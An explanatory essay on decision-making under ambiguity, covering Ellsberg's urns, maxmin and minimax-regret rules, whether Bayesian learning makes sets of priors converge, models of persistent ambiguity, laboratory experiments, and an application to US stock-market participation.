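# Does learning from data remove ambiguity and the value of robustness?

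## What do ambiguity and robustness mean, and what could learning change?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The standard method requires a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility for each result, which is a number for how good that result would be. The method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities. A casino can do this because it knows the odds of its roulette wheels. A health ministry with a new vaccine may instead have several forecasts that all fit the evidence and no good reason to choose one over the others.

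The casino faces risk, which is uncertainty with known or agreed probabilities. The ministry faces ambiguity, because several probability distributions remain credible and none is clearly the most credible. These distributions form an ambiguity set. A robust decision is chosen for how it performs across the whole set, usually under the distribution where it does worst, while an ordinary decision is the best one under a single estimated distribution.

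Robust decisions can perform worse because they guard against distributions that may turn out to be false. If data removed the ambiguity, this drawback would be temporary, because a system that kept learning would eventually no longer need robust decisions and could act on its best forecast. This argument combines several claims, and some can be true when others are false.

### Ellsberg's two urns

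Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked colleagues to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls, every ball either black or red. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the known urn whether the bet is on black or red.

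No single probability explains this. Let p be the probability that someone gives to drawing black from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for black means that p is below 1/2, but preferring it for red means that 1 − p is below 1/2, so p is above 1/2. Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern, because anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should simply choose the urn with the higher probability of winning. A pessimistic prior (a probability distribution held before seeing the data) cannot explain it either. As Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), someone who avoids the unknown urn because they think the winning colour is probably rare there should prefer that urn when the prize moves to the other colour.

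People who notice the contradiction do not always change their choices. Ellsberg described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He counted the statistician Leonard Savage among those who stood by theirs, even though these choices violate Savage's own axioms of rational choice.

### Choosing with a set of distributions

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed an explanation. Someone with too little information to form one prior keeps a set C of them, and values each option f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

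V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If C contains every p from 0.3 to 0.7 and utility equals the dollar amount, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth $30 and a bet on the known urn is worth $50, which matches Ellsberg's pattern.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, two of which are new. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them, whereas the classical axiom requires this for mixtures with any option. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. In the urn example, the mixture might be strictly better, because tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a chance of winning of exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms and some standard ones behaves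 as if minimising over some set C. On this reading, C describes a person's choices and need not match the set of distributions that the data have not ruled out. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allowed a statistical reading, in which C is the set of possible distributions, and it is on this reading that data could be expected to shrink C.

Savage suggested a different rule, minimax regret. An option's regret under a given distribution is how much less it earns than the most one could have earned knowing that distribution. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) equivalently defines an option's largest regret as the greatest expected gain from swapping it for another option.

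The rules can lead a farmer to choose different crops. Suppose the chance of a wet season is between 0.2 and 0.9, and the farmer's best estimate is 0.6. Payoffs are measured in utility.

| Crop | If wet | If dry | Expected at 0.2 | Expected at 0.6 | Expected at 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Maize | 80 | 20 | 32 | 56 | 74 | 16 |
| Sorghum | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

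Rice has the highest expected utility under the single estimate, at 60. Maxmin expected utility selects sorghum, whose worst case is 40, compared with 32 for maize and 20 for rice. Minimax regret compares each crop with the best one at the two ends of the range, where the shortfalls are largest. At 0.2 sorghum is best, and rice falls 20 short of it and maize 8. At 0.9 rice is best, and maize falls 16 short of it and sorghum 50. Maize has the smallest maximum shortfall, at 16, so minimax regret selects maize.

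The economist Charles Manski has long argued for the minimax regret rule. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, observes that maximin compares decisions by their worst absolute outcomes, while minimax regret compares them by their worst outcomes relative to what was achievable. A decision with small maximum regret is therefore nearly optimal whatever the truth is. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in treatment problems where even unlimited data would leave a range of possible effects, maximin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data, so someone using them might learn a good deal without ever acting on it.

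Minimax regret also has an odd property, which is that removing an option nobody would choose can change the choice. If sorghum is removed from the table, rice falls at most 12 short of maize, while maize still falls up to 16 short of rice, so the farmer switches from maize to rice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in which such pairwise choices form a cycle. The choice also depends on whether the farmer can plant a mix of crops. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, with two options under ambiguity, the minimax-regret choice is always to randomise between them if that is allowed. Here, with all three crops available, planting two sevenths of the land with rice and the rest with maize would cut the largest regret from 16 to about 11.4.

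Other rules are less extreme. Smooth ambiguity rules assign probabilities to the distributions themselves and use a concave function to lower the value of options whose expected utility varies a lot across distributions. Penalty-based rules, which come from robust control in engineering, take the worst case over a wide range of distributions but add a penalty that grows with each distribution's distance from a central estimate.

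Ellsberg's own rule took a weighted average of expected utility under the best estimate and expected utility in the worst case. The weight on the best estimate expresses confidence in it, and the worst case gets the remaining weight. Under this rule, the farmer plants sorghum if confidence is below 1/3, maize if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and rice if it is above 3/4. If learning raises confidence, the robust choice moves step by step towards the ordinary one.

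### What one observation does

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescaling the results so they add up to one. The updated distribution is the posterior.

Suppose the unknown urn holds either 75 black balls and 25 red, or the reverse. Someone who gives "mostly black" a prior probability of 0.5 and then draws a black ball gets a posterior of (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75. If they put the ball back, their probability that the next one is black is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, write the Bayesian model in this form, as an average of likelihoods weighted by the posterior.

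Prior-by-prior updating repeats the calculation for every prior in a set and keeps all the answers. If the priors for "mostly black" run from 0.2 to 0.8, then after one black ball they run from about 0.43 to 0.92. The forecasts of black on the next draw, which ran from 0.35 to 0.65, now run from about 0.46 to 0.71. The person with the single prior would bet on black from this urn, valuing that bet at 62.5 and a bet on the known urn at 50. The maxmin chooser still prefers the known urn, because she values the bet on this one at only 46.

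The range of probabilities has narrowed, but the highest odds are still 16 times the lowest. The lowest odds rose from 1:4 to 3:4 and the highest from 4:1 to 12:1, because Bayes' rule multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The probabilities converge only when evidence accumulates on one side and pushes them all towards 0 or 1. A red ball on the next draw would return the whole set to where it started. In Epstein and Schneider's more general model, the set of forecasts may also widen when new information is surprising.

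### The Bayesian objection

A committed Bayesian would object to using a set of priors at all. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as though maximising expected utility under one prior. Ellsberg's examples challenge one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, but it is an appealing one. It requires that if two options give the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. An agent who accepts the axioms averages over its uncertainty about the chance of rain, as it would over any other unknown. If the farmer's average is 0.6, the farmer should plant rice, whether that figure rests on long records or almost no evidence. Fear of a ruinous harvest belongs in the utilities. The same calculation gives the value of waiting for more data, since the agent can foresee how it would update. The Bayesian therefore sees no need for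 a separate principle of robustness.

The position also describes some artificial agents. Grau-Moya and colleagues start from earlier results on meta-learning, which trains a network with memory across many tasks so that it learns how to learn. According to these results, such training tends to produce Bayes-optimal behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that it acts in new situations as if it knew the probabilities.

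The reply is that the prior may be arbitrary. The best crop would have been maize if the farmer's average had been 0.45, and sorghum if it had been 0.3. If the evidence does not favour any of these averages over the others, the coherent farmer has chosen a crop based on an arbitrary number. Savage's axioms require beliefs to be consistent with one another, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of someone asked whether "Cydophines" are also "Abordites" before learning what either word means. A confident bet at 50 per cent seems no more rational in that case than admitting ignorance.

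A common way to fill the gap is to favour simple hypotheses. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that nobody has shown that preferring them promotes good decisions.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the set is arbitrary too, and ask why the farmer's range should stop at 0.2 rather than 0.1. Under a worst-case rule, the decision depends heavily on where the set ends, which the evidence seldom determines. The two sides can't settle the argument by inspecting priors, but they can hope that enough data will make it moot.

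### Three claims about learning

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe learning as the reduction of ambiguity to risk. As evidence comes in, the priors in the set grow more alike, and with infinite data they become equal, so taking the minimum over them has no effect. The conclusion that a learner therefore eventually stops needing robustness depends on three claims.

1. Agreement: the set of candidate forecasts shrinks to one.
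2. Accuracy: that forecast is right for the situation in which the decision pays off.
3. Redundancy: the robust decision then earns no more than the ordinary one.

Agreement among priors does not make them accurate. An agent with a single prior has agreement before it has seen any data. In the account of Grau-Moya and colleagues, even endless data only makes the priors converge on the best model in the class that the learner considers, and the truth may lie outside that class. For example, a farmer who assumes a constant chance of rain will become very sure of the historical average while the climate dries. The data may also come from the wrong population. Manski complains that economists prize experiments that are trustworthy for the people studied and neglect whether the findings carry over to the population that a policy would affect.

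The step from accuracy to redundancy looks safer. If the forecast is exactly right, the ordinary decision is the best on average by definition, and a robust one can at most tie with it. But data deliver accuracy only in the limit, and a small error can matter when the stakes are lopsided. Imagine a transaction that earns 1 almost every time and loses 1,000 once in 500 times. On average it loses about 1. A record of 1,000 past transactions has roughly a 14 per cent chance of containing no disaster at all, in which case the observed frequency is zero. That is off by only 0.002, yet the ordinary decision is to go ahead. Someone who guards against disaster rates up to 0.003 declines, and is right to. (Had the true rate been one in 5,000, the same caution would have forgone about 0.8 per transaction.)

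Learning may also never produce agreement. Epstein and Schneider argue that ambiguity need not vanish when poorly understood conditions keep changing, and Manski argues that it can remain even with unlimited data if the data are of the wrong kind.

Yet robustness can become redundant while the forecasts still differ. Suppose that new records raise the lower end of the farmer's range from 0.2 to 0.55. The chance of a wet season is still ambiguous, since it could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.9, but rice now has the highest expected utility throughout that range. The farmer would therefore choose rice under maxmin, minimax regret or the single estimate. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if, like rice here, it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set.

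## When does more data make ambiguity disappear?

The first of the three claims, that the candidate forecasts shrink to one, has strong mathematical support. That support starts with a result about a single prior. In 1949 the probabilist Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian who sees repeated independent draws will learn the truth under mild conditions. With finitely many hypotheses, the conditions are that the true one is among them, that the prior gives it some probability, however small, and that no two hypotheses make the same predictions. The posterior then concentrates on the true hypothesis with probability one. With infinitely many hypotheses, such as every share of white balls between 0 and 1, the guarantee can fail for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability zero.

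David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, compared two forecasters who watch the same data. If neither gives probability zero to any event that the other considers possible, each is certain in advance that their forecasts of the whole future will converge, even if the observations depend on one another. This condition is stricter than it looks because it covers events in the infinite future. Someone certain that 50% of an urn's balls are white and someone certain that 60% are white agree about which finite sequences of colours could occur. But each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, so no number of draws will change either forecast.

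Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, describe how in 2002 Marinacci extended Doob's result to sets of priors. In his setting, someone repeatedly draws a ball from the same ambiguous urn and puts it back. If every prior in the set gives positive probability to the urn's true composition, every posterior concentrates on that composition and the ambiguity fades.

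### Two priors and one urn

In an example from Marinacci and Massari, a learner believes that an urn holds three balls, either one white and two red or two white and one red, so the share of white is 1/3 or 2/3. She has two priors, one that assigns a probability of 1/2 to the share being 2/3 and another that assigns it 3/4.

A white ball is twice as likely under 2/3 as under 1/3, and a red ball is half as likely. Each white therefore doubles the odds on 2/3 and each red halves them, so only the lead of white over red matters. Call this lead d. The posterior odds on 2/3 are 2^d under the first prior and 3 · 2^d under the second. If π is the posterior probability of 2/3, the forecast of white on the next draw is

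π · 2/3 + (1 − π) · 1/3 = (1 + π)/3.

| Lead of white, d | Forecast from prior 1/2 | Forecast from prior 3/4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.641 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.6566 | 0.6632 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.66634 | 0.66656 | 0.0002 |

If the first ball is red, the gap widens slightly, from 0.083 to 0.089. But if the true share is 2/3, the lead grows by one every three draws on average. It reaches 10 after about 30 draws, and by then the difference between the two priors is too small to affect any practical bet.

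How quickly the gap closes depends on the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives to 2/3. With these two priors, a lead of 5 brings the gap below 0.01. If the set instead contained every prior that gives each composition at least 1/10, the lead would have to be 9, and with a floor of 1/1,000 it would have to be 15. With no floor, no lead would be enough, because for any lead, some prior would give 2/3 too little probability for the evidence to overcome. The theorems therefore assume a compact set of strictly positive priors, which guarantees a floor when the list of hypotheses is finite.

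### When the truth is not on the list

Doob's theorem and Marinacci's extension assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Marinacci and Massari drop this assumption, and their definition of fading ambiguity accordingly makes no reference to the truth. Ambiguity fades on a sequence of observations if the largest distance between any two forecasts of the next observation goes to zero:

lim (t → ∞) sup (μ′, μ″ in C) Σ_x | P_μ″(x | first t observations) − P_μ′(x | first t observations) | = 0.

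Here C is the set of priors, and P_μ is the forecast that starts from prior μ. When this holds and utility is bounded, the gap between the best and worst expected utilities of any bet on the next observation shrinks to zero, so a maxmin chooser and an ordinary one come to value the bet alike. The definition covers only the next observation because prior-by-prior updating can lead people to abandon earlier plans, which cannot happen with a one-step bet.

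The paper has three theorems, all for a finite list of models. The first concerns the observed data alone. A model is a "strong maximum likelihood" model if every rival's likelihood, divided by this model's likelihood, tends to a finite limit. If only one model has this property, all those ratios tend to zero. Ambiguity then fades because the priors' odds on the rivals stay within fixed bounds, while the likelihood ratios that multiply them tend to zero.

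Theorem 2 instead starts from the true process and measures each model's error by its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that process, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two per observation. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, with one prior and independent draws, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest divergence if that model is unique. Theorem 2 extends this result to sets of priors and to dependent observations.

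Theorem 3 allows several models to fit equally well forever, as long as the true process gives every outcome a positive probability after every history. Under that condition, models that keep fitting equally well must eventually make the same predictions. Without it, two models could agree on everything that happens but disagree about an outcome that never happens.

Now suppose that the urn's true share of white is 3/5, which the learner considers impossible. The KL divergence is about 0.010 for 2/3 and 0.148 for 1/3, so both posteriors settle on 2/3 and her ambiguity vanishes, even though her forecast is wrong. White's lead grows by one every five draws on average instead of every three, but her experience is otherwise much as before.

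Someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if the next ball is white. It costs 0.63 but is worth 0.60. As a maxmin chooser, she values it at the lower of her two forecasts. That forecast is just under 0.63 when the lead is 3, so she refuses at any lead up to 3. At a lead of 4, which takes 20 draws on average to reach, the lower forecast rises to 0.647 and she buys. As learning removes the ambiguity that happened to keep her from buying, she soon buys almost every ticket offered, expecting to gain nearly 0.04 on each but losing 0.03 on average.

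A statistician checking her work would notice the problem, because 1,000 draws would produce about 600 white balls, while the expected number for a share of 2/3 is 667, give or take 15. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, and does not test whether the best of them fits the data well.

The order of the draws can also mislead her. Marinacci and Massari consider a sequence that repeats white, white, red forever. Both posteriors again converge to 2/3, which is the right long-run frequency, but someone who knew the pattern could predict every ball.

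### A tie between two wrong models

If the true share is 1/2, both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each draw is equally likely to be white or red, so the lead has no trend, and with probability one it returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, the forecasts return to their starting values of 0.500 and 0.583, so by the definition above, the ambiguity never fades.

This persistence is weaker than it sounds. After 10,000 draws, one colour or the other typically leads by around 100, and the chance that the lead is within 5 of zero is only about 4 per cent. After many draws, therefore, the two priors usually agree almost perfectly, on either 2/3 or 1/3, and occasionally they switch together from one to the other. The learner is confident but wrong far more often than the learner faces ambiguity. If the colours strictly alternate, by contrast, the lead returns to zero on every second draw,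 and so does the disagreement between the priors.

Marinacci and Massari observe that, with a finite list of models of independent draws, exact ties occur only for exceptional true values. This suggests that lasting ambiguity should be rare, but they are wary of that conclusion because real models are not picked at random. They give the example of the stock market, where investors have several models of returns and no statistical test clearly favours one, despite abundant data. Near-ties also resolve slowly. If the true share of white were 0.51, the lead would take about 500 draws on average to reach 10.

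### Letting in every share

The learner's list was very short, so a natural remedy is to include every share between 0 and 1. Massari and Newton (2020) show in *When does ambiguity fade away?* that this removes the ties.

Suppose each of her priors is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown share. A Beta prior with parameters α and β works as though she had already seen α white balls and β red ones. After n draws, w of them white, her forecast of white is (α + w)/(α + β + n). If α and β can each be anything from 1 to 4, the forecasts run from 0.2 to 0.8 before any draws. After n draws, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is 3/(n + 5), whatever colours she draws. This is about 0.03 after 100 draws and 0.003 after 1,000. The forecasts all approach the true share, whether it is 1/2 or 3/5. If it is 3/5, she ends up refusing the ticket at 0.63.

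Agreement comes more slowly for this learner because she allows every share, not just two hypotheses. Shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size takes her about ten times as much data, whereas with two hypotheses each further step in the lead roughly halved the gap once one of them was well ahead.

Massari and Newton's theorem covers most of the standard distributions, including the Gaussian and the Poisson. The set of priors must be compact, and each prior must be continuous and give some weight to every region of possible values. Ambiguity then fades on every sequence in which the best-fitting parameter stays within bounds. For the urn, the frequency of white must stay away from 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that, as data accumulate, almost all of the likelihood gathers in a narrowing region around the best-fitting value. A continuous prior is nearly flat across such a narrow region, so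 the choice of prior hardly matters.

The theorem doesn't require a true share to exist, and it holds even if the best-fitting value never settles. Someone could arrange longer and longer runs of each colour so that the frequency of white swings between 0.4 and 0.6 for ever. All the forecasts would swing with it and still agree with each other. If the colours strictly alternated, the forecasts would all converge on 1/2 even though the next colour was certain, because the learners allow for every share but not for patterns in the order.

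The limit on the size of α and β matters here too. Without it, the forecasts would still cover everything between 0 and 1 after any amount of data, because some prior would always have α and β large enough that the draws barely changed its forecast.

When the conditions hold, economic theories that rely on ambiguity may apply only for a limited time. Massari and Newton give the example of investors who disagree, and so trade speculatively, because their shared beliefs are ambiguous. Once the ambiguity has faded, it can no longer explain speculation. Similarly, a model of portfolio choice with an ambiguous parameter eventually becomes the classical model without one.

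### Learners who stay ambiguous

Ambiguity can last because the urn's contents change, but it can also last when the urn is fixed, if the learner represents or updates her beliefs differently. Zimper (2011), in *Do Bayesians Learn Their Way Out of Ambiguity?*, studied learners whose valuations combine expected utility with extra weight on the best and worst outcomes. He tried several updating rules. Under three of them, the optimistic, pessimistic and full Bayesian rules, more data increased the ambiguity.

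The full Bayesian rule shows how this can happen. Let δ be the weight on the extremes, and let p be the probability that the learner's ordinary belief gave to the data she has now seen. The rule changes the weight to

δ / (δ + (1 − δ)p).

The probability p of an exact record of draws shrinks as the record grows. Suppose δ starts at 0.01 and the learner believes the urn is half white. Any exact sequence of ten colours has probability 1/1,024, so after ten draws δ rises to about 0.91. The learner began almost as an expected-utility maximiser but now puts most of the weight on the best and worst cases.

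The formula is Bayes' rule with a rival hypothesis that has prior probability δ and predicted the data with certainty. A rival that fits every possible record perfectly will always outperform a hypothesis whose predictions could fail. For a pessimist, the full Bayesian rule gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating of a very large set that contains, for every record, a prior that partly predicted it. This result does not apply to Marinacci and Massari's theorems because they allow only mixtures of a fixed list of models.

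The same starting beliefs can still lead to a different outcome under another updating rule. Zimper found that consistent learning does occur under a fourth rule, proposed by the economists Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker. But this result applies only to agents who no longer show any attitude to ambiguity after one round of updating, so it cannot describe people whose ambiguity aversion fades gradually.

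Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, keep sets of priors and Bayes' rule but add a step in which the learner discards priors whose expected log-likelihood falls too far below the best in the set. A "stubbornness" parameter sets the cutoff. By Doob's theorem, beliefs that start from priors giving the truth some probability converge as data accumulate, so lasting ambiguity in this model must come from priors that exclude the truth.

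Suppose the set contains every prior that is certain of a single share, and the true share is 1/2. Bayes' rule cannot change these priors, so the set shrinks only if the learner discards some of them. If she keeps every prior whose log-loss is at most 5 per cent above the lowest, those certain of shares from about 0.37 to 0.63 remain in the limit. If she keeps only those with the lowest log-loss, only the prior certain of 1/2 remains. How much ambiguity remains in the limit therefore depends on the tolerance she chooses, and more draws from the urn cannot tell her which tolerance to choose.

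### What people do

Zimper and Ma built their model to accommodate an experiment in which people went on violating Savage's sure-thing principle. Subjects answered 30 questions about bets on an urn with balls of three colours in unknown proportions. One group saw which ball was drawn after each bet, while the other saw no draws and could learn only by thinking about the questions. Violations fell only in the group that saw no draws, although the experimenters had expected them to fall faster in the other group. However, the questions formed pairs, and the group that saw the draws saw one between the two questions of each pair. A consistent subject whose beliefs shifted after that draw could look inconsistent, although the experimenters doubted that one ball would shift beliefs much.

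Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, measured how strongly people react to draws of marbles from an urn. They recruited 113 students at Purdue University, who chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a bet that paid $33 for a black marble and $5 otherwise. For 56 of the students, the experimenters built four urns in full view and a participant picked one at random, so everyone could work out the odds of each composition. The other 57 faced an ambiguous urn, which could also be a quarter, a half or three quarters black, but they did not know how the experimenters had chosen its marbles. Each group saw twelve draws, in four batches of three.

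The two groups started with almost the same beliefs, putting the chance of black at about 0.47 and 0.48, but they learned differently. In the model that Moreno and Rosokha fitted, each new batch counts β times as much as the one before, and β is 1 for a Bayesian. The estimated β was 1.00 for the urn with known odds and 1.41 for the ambiguous one. If people kept learning about the ambiguous urn this way, the latest batch would always carry about 29 per cent of the total weight, and their beliefs would never settle. Four batches are too few to tell whether people would continue to learn this way. All the bets were also on black, so the experiment cannot separate a dislike of ambiguity from a suspicion that black marbles were rare.

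The convergence theorems assume prior-by-prior updating, which describes many people but far from all. Ngangoué (2021), in *Learning under ambiguity: An experiment in gradual information processing*, asked subjects for the prices at which they would buy and sell an asset with an ambiguous payoff. The prices given by 54 per cent of subjects were consistent with prior-by-prior updating. The main alternative tested was to keep only the priors that best explain the data.

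Other experiments separate what people believe from how they treat ambiguity. In *The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) found that their subjects' probabilities were close to the true frequencies. The subjects showed little pessimism, but they were insensitive to likelihood, reacting too weakly to differences between more and less probable events. More information moved them towards expected utility, but even those with the most information still deviated substantially from it. An abstract of an early version, posted for a Toulouse School of Economics seminar (2013), describes bets on companies newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Newly listed shares start with no price history, so the researchers could control how much each subject saw. In that version, information greatly reduced the insensitivity but left pessimism largely unchanged.

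Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning under ambiguity: An experimental investigation*, varied how many draws from an urn people saw before betting. They asked each subject to estimate the chance of winning, and separately to say what known chance of winning would be equally attractive. The difference between the two answers reflects the subject's attitude to ambiguity. Learning moved this attitude towards neutrality. With small samples, the change in attitude affected choices about as much as people's departures from Bayes' rule did.

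This complicates the theory, which assumes that people's attitude to ambiguity stays fixed and data change only their forecasts. If experience also makes people less averse to ambiguity, their choices can approach the ordinary ones before their forecasts agree. But their aversion may not fade at the right rate. Someone who stops worrying about ambiguity after a dozen draws from the urn with a share of 3/5 might buy the losing ticket at a lead of 3 instead of 4, because the average of the two forecasts is by then about 0.64.

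The artificial agents that Grau-Moya and colleagues built in 2022 got their attitude to ambiguity entirely from training. The researchers first trained 20 networks on urns with marbles of certain colours. A further network then learned to act on the 20 networks' estimates, including those for urns with blue marbles, which the 20 had never seen and disagreed about. When blue marbles carried a penalty in training, the combined agent later avoided urns with yellow marbles, a colour new to all of the networks. When blue marbles carried a reward, it sought out urns with yellow ones. The researchers did not test whether training the 20 networks on yellow marbles would make their disagreement disappear.

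## Why can ambiguity remain after unlimited data when conditions vary?

Every draw from a fixed urn is evidence about the next because the contents stay the same. Many learners face conditions that can change. A doctor's next patient may differ from all the earlier ones, and next month's stock returns will come from an economy that has changed since last month. Epstein and Schneider model a learner who does not understand such changes well enough to predict them. She can learn whatever stays constant, but her set of forecasts for the next observation never shrinks to a single forecast.

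### Three urns

Epstein and Schneider motivate their model with bets on urns of five balls, each black or white. A fair coin decides the colour of one ball, the coin ball, but the learner does not see the result. She then watches a long series of draws.

Besides the coin ball, the known urn holds two black balls and two white ones. The unknown urn also holds four other balls, but she knows only that at least one is black and at least one is white, so one, two or three may be black. In both urns, each ball goes back after it is drawn. The changing urn follows the same rule as the unknown urn, except that a new administrator replaces the four other balls before every draw, while the coin ball keeps its colour. No administrator knows what the earlier ones did or which colours came out.

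Before the first draw, she has the same information about the unknown urn and the changing urn. In the worst case, only one of the four other balls is black, and the chance of drawing black is (1 + 1/2)/5 = 0.3. After one black draw, the lowest chance that the next ball is black rises to about 0.333 for the unknown urn but only about 0.314 for the changing one. With the unknown urn, a worst case of one black ball among the four must apply to both draws, and a black draw from such an urn is good evidence that the coin ball is black. With the changing urn, she can fear that the first administrator put in three black balls and that the next will put in only one. Three black balls would make the first draw weak evidence about the coin ball.

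She would therefore rather bet on black from the unknown urn. In the long run, she learns that urn's share of black and treats the urn like a known one with the same record, but she never treats the changing urn this way.

### The learnable and the unlearnable

In the model, the learnable part is a parameter θ that stays the same. For the changing urn, θ is the colour of the coin ball. The learner starts with a set M₀ of priors over θ. Here M₀ contains only the 50:50 prior that the coin toss justifies.

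A set L of likelihoods represents the part that she does not try to learn. Each likelihood gives the chance of every outcome for each value of θ. If she expects an administrator to put in λ black balls, the chance of black is (λ + 1)/5 with a black coin ball and λ/5 with a white one. L contains a likelihood for each λ from 1 to 3, and any of these likelihoods could apply to any draw.

A theory of the past consists of one prior μ₀ from M₀ and one likelihood for each draw so far. The learner works out how probable each theory makes the observed draws s₁, …, s_t, and keeps the theory if

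Σ_θ μ₀(θ) ℓ₁(s₁ | θ) ··· ℓ_t(s_t | θ) ≥ α × (the highest such probability under any theory).

She applies Bayes' rule to the theories that pass, which gives a set M_t of posteriors over θ. The threshold α is above 0 and at most 1. At 1 only the best-fitting theories survive, and lower values are more lenient. She repeats the test on the whole record after each draw, so a theory that failed earlier can return. Her forecasts of the next draw then combine every surviving posterior with every likelihood in L:

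P_t = { Σ_θ μ(θ) ℓ(· | θ) : μ in M_t, ℓ in L }.

The test removes theories about past draws but leaves L unchanged, because she believes she can learn nothing about the next administrator from what an earlier one did.

More data can initially increase her ambiguity, even about θ. Epstein and Schneider calculate that with α = 0.1, the probability of a black coin ball ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 after three black draws out of five. With α = 0.001, the range widens between the fifth draw and the twentieth, even though the share of black draws stays at 3/5. A longer record allows more extreme explanations. For example, six black draws out of ten would be strong evidence for a black coin ball if each urn had held only one other black ball. Larger samples eventually narrow the range.

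### What remains in the limit

Epstein and Schneider's Theorem 1 covers the case in which θ has finitely many possible values and the frequency of each outcome s converges to some φ(s). Define

H(θ) = Σ_s φ(s) · max over ℓ in L of log ℓ(s | θ).

This is the average log-likelihood of the data if θ gets the most favourable likelihood for every outcome. Suppose that one value, θ*, has a higher H than any other. Suppose also that at least one prior gives θ* positive probability, and that all the priors that do so give it at least some fixed minimum. Then, with probability one,

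μ_t(θ*) → 1 uniformly over the posteriors in M_t, and P_t → { ℓ(· | θ*) : ℓ in L }.

She becomes certain about θ, but the ambiguity in L stays as large as ever.

For the changing urn, the chance of black on the first draw is (λ + 1/2)/5, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If more than half of the draws are black in the long run, θ* is a black coin ball. The chance of black is then (λ + 1)/5, which runs from 0.4 to 0.8. Unlimited data have moved the interval up by 0.1 without narrowing it. A maxmin chooser now values a $100 bet on black at $40, up from $30, but the same bet on a known urn with a black coin ball is worth $60.

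### Stock returns

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to monthly returns on US stocks from 1926 to 2004. They write the expected return in month t as θ + λ_t. The investor can learn θ, while λ_t can be anything between −λ̄ and λ̄ and reflects influences that change from month to month in ways that she does not understand. After t months, her possible expected returns fill the interval

sample mean ± (λ̄ + σ · √(−2 ln α) / √t),

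where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns. Its value in the data is 5.48 per cent. With α = 0.1, the term that depends on t is about 1.07 per cent after 120 months and 0.38 per cent after 948, the full length of the record. λ̄ stays the same. Epstein and Schneider set it to either zero or 0.1 per cent a month, and the larger value leaves a range of 2.4 percentage points in the yearly expected return however long the record becomes. By these numbers, no real investor would live to see the permanent part dominate, because the sampling error would take about 1,150 years to fall to 0.1 per cent.

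Even so, λ̄ has a large effect on how much she invests. An investor with logarithmic utility who looks only at the next trading period and trusts her estimate sets the share of her wealth in stocks equal to the expected excess return divided by the variance. The ambiguity-averse investor does the same with the lowest expected return in her interval, and buys no stocks if that return does not exceed the safe rate. Since the monthly variance is only about 0.003, a λ̄ of 0.001 cuts her share by 33 percentage points.

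In Epstein and Schneider's calculations for 1960 to 2004, the Bayesian investor holds an average of 176 per cent of her wealth in stocks, so she borrows to invest. Her share has no upward trend because it depends on the estimate, not on how many months of data support it. With α = 0.15 and λ̄ = 0, the ambiguity-averse investor's share grows from 5.8 per cent in December 1976 to 59.3 per cent in December 2004. With λ̄ at 0.1 per cent, the 2004 share would be about 26 per cent, and she would stay out of the market for long periods.

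A Bayesian with a specially chosen prior could match the first ambiguity-averse investor's holdings in both 1976 and 2004. But she would have to be almost certain in 1926 that stocks would do worse than the safe asset, expecting a premium of −6.4 per cent a year with a standard deviation of only 0.9. She would then have bet against stocks in every year before 1963, whereas the ambiguity-averse investor held more than 20 per cent of her wealth in them in the early 1960s.

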